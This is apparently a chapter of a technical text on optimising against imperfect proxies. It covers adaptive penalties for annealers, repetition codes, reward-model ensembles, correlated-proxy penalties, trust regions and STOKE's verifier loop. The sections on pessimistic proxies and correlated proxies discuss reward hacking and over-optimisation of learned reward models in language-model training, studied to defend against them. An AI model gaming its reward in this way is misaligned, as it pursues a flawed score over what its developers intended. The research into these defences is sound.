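Finding the best combination is again NP-hard, so Kužel and colleagues adjust the price between runs. If a run chooses too many options, they raise the price by 2L times the excess. If it chooses too few, they lower the price by 2L times the shortfall. They also increase L each time. In the example without the bonus, they might start with a price of 3 and L = 0.5. The first run returns two options, which together score 2.5, while the 5 alone scores 2. That is one option too many, so they raise the price to 4 and, say, double L to 1. The second run returns the 5, which now scores 1, while the pair scores 0.

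They tested this on 270 graphs with 40 to 160 vertices. The task was to choose a fixed number of vertices with as few edges as possible between them. The fixed weights in the comparison were the lowest their theory guarantees, calculated from the known best answers.

| Search | Adjusted price and penalty | Fixed price and penalty | Fixed penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 100% | 8.5% | 4.4% |
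| Steepest hill climbing from 500 starts | 92.4% | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| MQLib, a library of 39 search methods | 100% | 97.4% | 94.4% |

The percentages show how often each search found the optimum. Hill climbing ran on only 225 of the graphs. The fixed weights averaged 26 with a price and 52 without one, while the adjusted weights ended at about 0.1. Annealing with fixed weights did worse than repeatedly removing the vertex with the most connections, a simple rule that found the optimum for 17.8 per cent of the graphs.

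In every fixed version, the highest-scoring solution was also the right one, so a perfect search would have found it. The failures came from barriers that the penalty created. More computing did little to overcome them. For the fixed price and penalty, increasing the number of annealing runs from 10 to 1,000 raised the success rate from 1.9 to 8.5 per cent. MQLib's results show that a more versatile search can compensate for a poorly designed score, at least on graphs of this size.

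Delacour (2025), in *Self-Adaptive Ising Machines for Constrained Optimization*, found a similar advantage in choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. On 20 problems with 100 items each, he compared 2,000 short annealing runs, with the penalty adjusted after each, with ten long runs under a fixed, hand-tuned penalty. Both methods used the same total amount of computation. Solutions within the weight limit averaged 99.0 per cent of the best possible value with the adjusted penalty and 80.7 per cent with the fixed one. About half of the results under each method exceeded the limit, but the computer can discard those.

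None of these methods requires measuring V, because anyone can check whether a solution breaks a constraint. The weights on density and congestion in AlphaChip's cost function are harder to set. A crowded layout is legal but somewhat worse, so the only way to find the right weights is to compare finished chips.

### Repetition codes in annealing hardware

Heavy penalties also reduce precision. *GNN-Guided Graph Coarsening and Adaptive QUBO Penalties* (2026), a paper on planning delivery routes, sets its penalty weights at 5 to 15 times an upper limit on the total cost, with further adjustments. For 20 customers and a longest possible leg of 10 kilometres, that limit would be 200 and the largest weight 3,000. Saving one kilometre would change the score by a three-thousandth of that weight. A device with 8-bit coefficients can represent only 256 levels, so rounding would erase the difference.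 *Coefficient-Range Mitigation on an 8-Bit Coherent Ising Machine* (2026) describes the same remedy that Kužel and colleagues use, a linear term that allows a smaller penalty.

On a D-Wave device, Kužel and colleagues had to represent each variable by a chain of physical spins, and the coupling that holds a chain together is a penalty too. At the chain strength they chose, adding or removing an edge changed a coupling by only 1.7 per cent of the device's range. Even so, 95 per cent of the readings on the 140-vertex graphs contained at least one broken chain. Stronger chains would have broken less often but left even less of the range for the edges, making a control error of fixed size larger relative to the differences in value that matter.

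A *repetition code*, such as the one with three tied copies that Pearson and colleagues tested, averages out part of this error. With n copies, independent errors shrink by a factor of √n relative to the intended couplings. In the earlier calculation with 100 near-optimal alternatives and σ = 0.05, three copies would raise the true optimum's chance of outscoring them all from 10 to 97 per cent.

Pearson and colleagues found that the benefit grew with problem size. The time their D-Wave devices needed to find the optimum of noisy problems grew faster than an exact classical algorithm's time without the code, and more slowly with it. A √3 reduction in error could explain only part of this improvement. They attribute the rest to better search, because the extra spin that ties the three copies together also makes barriers lower and narrower for quantum annealing.

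Abe, Hino and Tanaka (2026) isolated this effect in *Structural Comparison of Error Mitigation Methods for Ising Machines* by running coupled copies in simulated annealing on an ordinary computer, which has no control errors to correct. They compared two designs on the problem of assigning 12 facilities to 12 locations. One tied every copy to a central layer, as Pearson's code does, and the other tied each copy to its two neighbours in a ring. With 30 layers and strong coupling, the central design almost never returned a legal assignment, while the ring returned legal assignments at every coupling strength they tried.

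The proposed explanation for the failure is averaging. An assignment uses 144 yes-or-no variables, of which only 12 are "yes". If many copies hold different assignments, the majority value of nearly every variable is "no", so the central layer loses the information about where the facilities go. The ring avoids this because each copy interacts with only two others. With moderate coupling, it also found better assignments than independent copies did, a gain that can't have come from correcting errors, and its lead widened as the problems grew to 20 facilities.

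Repetition codes need no measurement of V, but they only make the device follow the user's coefficients more closely, right or wrong.

### Pessimistic proxies

When nobody knows where a proxy's errors are, an engineer can lower its scores for solutions it has little evidence about. For example, the engineer can train several proxies and use the lowest score. Suppose five reward models each have a 20 per cent chance of overrating a certain bad text. If their mistakes are independent, the lowest score is too high only 0.03 per cent of the time. But if shared training data causes all of them to overrate the text 10 per cent of the time, the lowest score is too high at least that often, however many models there are.

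Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a larger reward model as V, as Gao and colleagues had. With best-of-n sampling, pessimistic scoring practically eliminated over-optimisation. With reinforcement learning, it reduced over-optimisation, and a small KL penalty prevented the rest. These results are good evidence about errors that come from random differences between models, but not about errors shared with the larger model.

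*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the reward models in an ensemble share errors. Ensembles of models pre-trained separately performed better than ensembles of models that differed only in their fine-tuning. Even these ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members sometimes made similar mistakes. A stopping rule based on agreement between two proxies fails for the same reason when both proxies share an error.

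Pessimism also penalises good but unusual solutions. The lowest of five independent, normally distributed scores averages 1.16 standard deviations below the true value. A familiar design worth 8, with a standard deviation of 1 between proxies, would get a lowest score of about 6.8. A new design worth 10, with a standard deviation of 4, would get about 5.3, so the search would choose the worse design.

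*Conservative objective models*, which Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021, need only one proxy and a fixed set of designs with known values. Training repeatedly starts from known designs and climbs a number of steps on the current proxy. It then lowers the scores of the designs reached and raises the scores of the known designs, while keeping the known designs' scores close to their measured values. If a climb finds a high score that no data support, nothing offsets the reduction. This targets the kind of error that worried Garrabrant, where climbing leads to points that random sampling would almost never find.

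In tests, the method did better than several existing methods on tasks that included protein sequences, robot bodies and superconducting materials. For some of these tasks V was itself a trained model, so the results are weaker evidence about real materials and proteins. The protection also depends on the climbs used in training, so an engineer who later switches to larger moves or to annealing may find overrated designs that those climbs did not reach.

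### Correlated proxies

Another kind of pessimism starts from the correlation between U and V. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare a search with a *reference policy*, an existing way of choosing solutions. They call a proxy correlated if its correlation r with V is positive over the solutions the reference policy chooses. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy gives a lower V than the reference policy does. In the running example, an annealer whose expected V has fallen from 6.6 to 1 isn't yet hacking by this definition if the reference policy is a random draw, which gives an expected V of only 0.08.

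To prevent hacking, they maximise

E[U] − σ·√(1 − r²)·√χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of U under the reference policy. The last factor measures how far the search has moved away from that policy. If p₀(x) is the probability of solution x under the reference policy and p(x) its probability under the search, then χ² is the sum of p(x)²/p₀(x), minus 1.

Squaring the probabilities penalizes rare exploits much more heavily than a KL penalty does, so making exploits rarer and more extreme no longer reduces the penalty. In the earlier example of Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed construction, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 100,000 further reduces the KL divergence but increases √χ² from about 316 to about 3,200.

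Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead optimise against the worst V that is consistent with the correlation. Let z be the search's gain in average U over the reference policy, in standard deviations. The gain in V, also in standard deviations, is then at least

r·z − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − z²).

The bound splits the search's movement into two parts. The part that follows U has length z and raises V in proportion to r. The remaining part, of length √(χ² − z²), doesn't affect U, but in the worst case it goes in the direction in which V falls fastest.

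In the running example, with random draws as the reference policy, a search with Laidlaw's penalty returns the exploit 2.0 per cent of the time and has an expected V of 7.6. Maximising Liu's bound reduces the exploit's share to 1.2 per cent and raises expected V to 7.8, about the same as the quantilizer. Both methods do better than annealing at the best fixed temperature.

These results use the true correlation of 0.97. If the engineer relies on a small random check and sets r to exactly 1, the penalties vanish and both methods return the exploit. But under Liu's method, any positive r below about 0.9997 gives the same result as 0.97 in this example, so the engineer only has to assume that the proxy is slightly imperfect.

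The guarantee weakens quickly as the search becomes more selective. If scores are normally distributed and the search draws at random from the top 10 per cent, the bound guarantees an improvement only if r is above 0.81. For the top 1 per cent r must exceed 0.96, and for the top 0.1 per cent it must exceed 0.994. The bound guarantees nothing for solutions that the reference policy never produces, because the correlation does not cover them. The choice of reference policy therefore matters as much as the choice of base distribution does for a quantilizer.

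Laidlaw and colleagues report that their penalty reduced reward hacking more than earlier methods did in four realistic settings, including training language models on human feedback. Liu and colleagues' method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw's in five environments, which is partly to be expected because it optimises the worst case. The more informative result is that its average reward was also higher and varied less over a wide range of correlations between proxy and true reward.

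### Trust regions

A *trust-region method* tests the proxy against V during the search. It lets the search move at most a distance D before the next test, and adjusts D according to how well the proxy predicted the last result. The thresholds for adjusting D vary, but a common version works like this.

1. Find the solution with the highest U within distance D of the present one.
2. Measure V there, and divide the real gain by the gain that U predicted.
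3. Move only if the real gain is positive.
4. If the ratio is below ¼, cut D to a quarter. If it is above ¾, double D.

In the earlier tilt example, V = 10 − (x − 50)²/100 and U adds an error of 0.2x, so U is highest at x = 60. A search that starts at x = 20 with D = 20 takes these steps.

| Present x | Proposed x | Predicted gain | Real gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 12 | 8 | Moves |
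| 40 | 60 | 4 | 0 | Stays, and D falls to 5 |
| 40 | 45 | 1.75 | 0.75 | Moves |
| 45 | 50 | 1.25 | 0.25 | Moves, and D falls to 1.25 |
| 50 | 51.25 | 0.23 | −0.02 | Stays, and D falls again |

The search ends at the best value of V, even though nobody corrected the proxy. In the running example, it also rejects the move from a good solution to the exploit, because the predicted gain is 2 but the real gain is −18.

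The test requires one true measurement for every proposal. An engineer can let an annealer make thousands of moves on U within the limit and measure only the result, but even a few dozen measurements may be too many if each requires a finished chip. Noise increases the number needed. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 1, estimating a difference in V to within about 0.1 takes about 200 measurements of each solution. Near the optimum, the gains are so small that detecting them takes too many measurements to continue the test. A proxy fitted to V's slopes as well as its values would predict the effects of short moves better and waste fewer measurements.

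A trust region can't find improvements that the proxy doesn't show. In the row where U falls by 0.1 with every step forward from an even-numbered solution, a search with D = 1 never proposes that step, although it would raise V.

In reinforcement learning, the term also means a limit on how much the model may change in one step. That limit usually doesn't involve measuring V. A model can stay within it at every step and still drift far towards an exploit over thousands of steps.

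### Counterexamples

Another way to use true measurements is to correct the proxy each time the search finds an error in it. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2013) did this in *Stochastic Superoptimization*. Their program, STOKE, searches for faster versions of short, loop-free pieces of machine code. The original code defines what the new version must do, so a computer can check exactly whether the new version is correct.

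1. Change the program slightly and accept or reject the change by the Metropolis rule. The score combines the number of wrong output bits on a set of test inputs with an estimate of the running time.
2. When a program passes all the tests, give it to a *verifier*, which tries to prove that its output matches the original's for every possible input.
3. If the verifier finds an input on which they differ, add that input to the tests and continue the search.

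Suppose the original program returns the larger of two numbers, and in every test the first number is larger. A program that returns the first number passes all the tests and is faster, so it scores better than any correct program. The verifier finds that it fails on the inputs 1 and 2. When this case is added to the tests, the program loses its high score.

More random tests would be a poor substitute for the verifier, because a program that is wrong on one input in a million passes 100 random tests 99.99 per cent of the time. But the verifier is too slow to check every program the search considers, so STOKE uses it only on those that pass the tests. Counting wrong bits also helps guide the search by giving partial credit for partly correct outputs, which GenProg mostly did not do.

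STOKE started from unoptimised code and matched or beat the best output of standard compilers. On one cryptographic routine, its version ran 1.6 times as fast as the compiler's. Estimated running time is still a proxy, so Schkufza and colleagues timed the best candidates before choosing one.

Few other fields have a verifier. For a protein or a chip, finding a counterexample means making or simulating the design and measuring V. In the running example, one measurement is enough. The engineer finds that the exploit is worth −10 and corrects its score, and the next search returns a good solution. With 100 unrelated exploits, the same procedure could take 100 measurements. The procedure is much faster when one counterexample exposes many errors. If each new test rules out half of the remaining wrong programs, ten tests reduce 1,000 wrong programs to about one.
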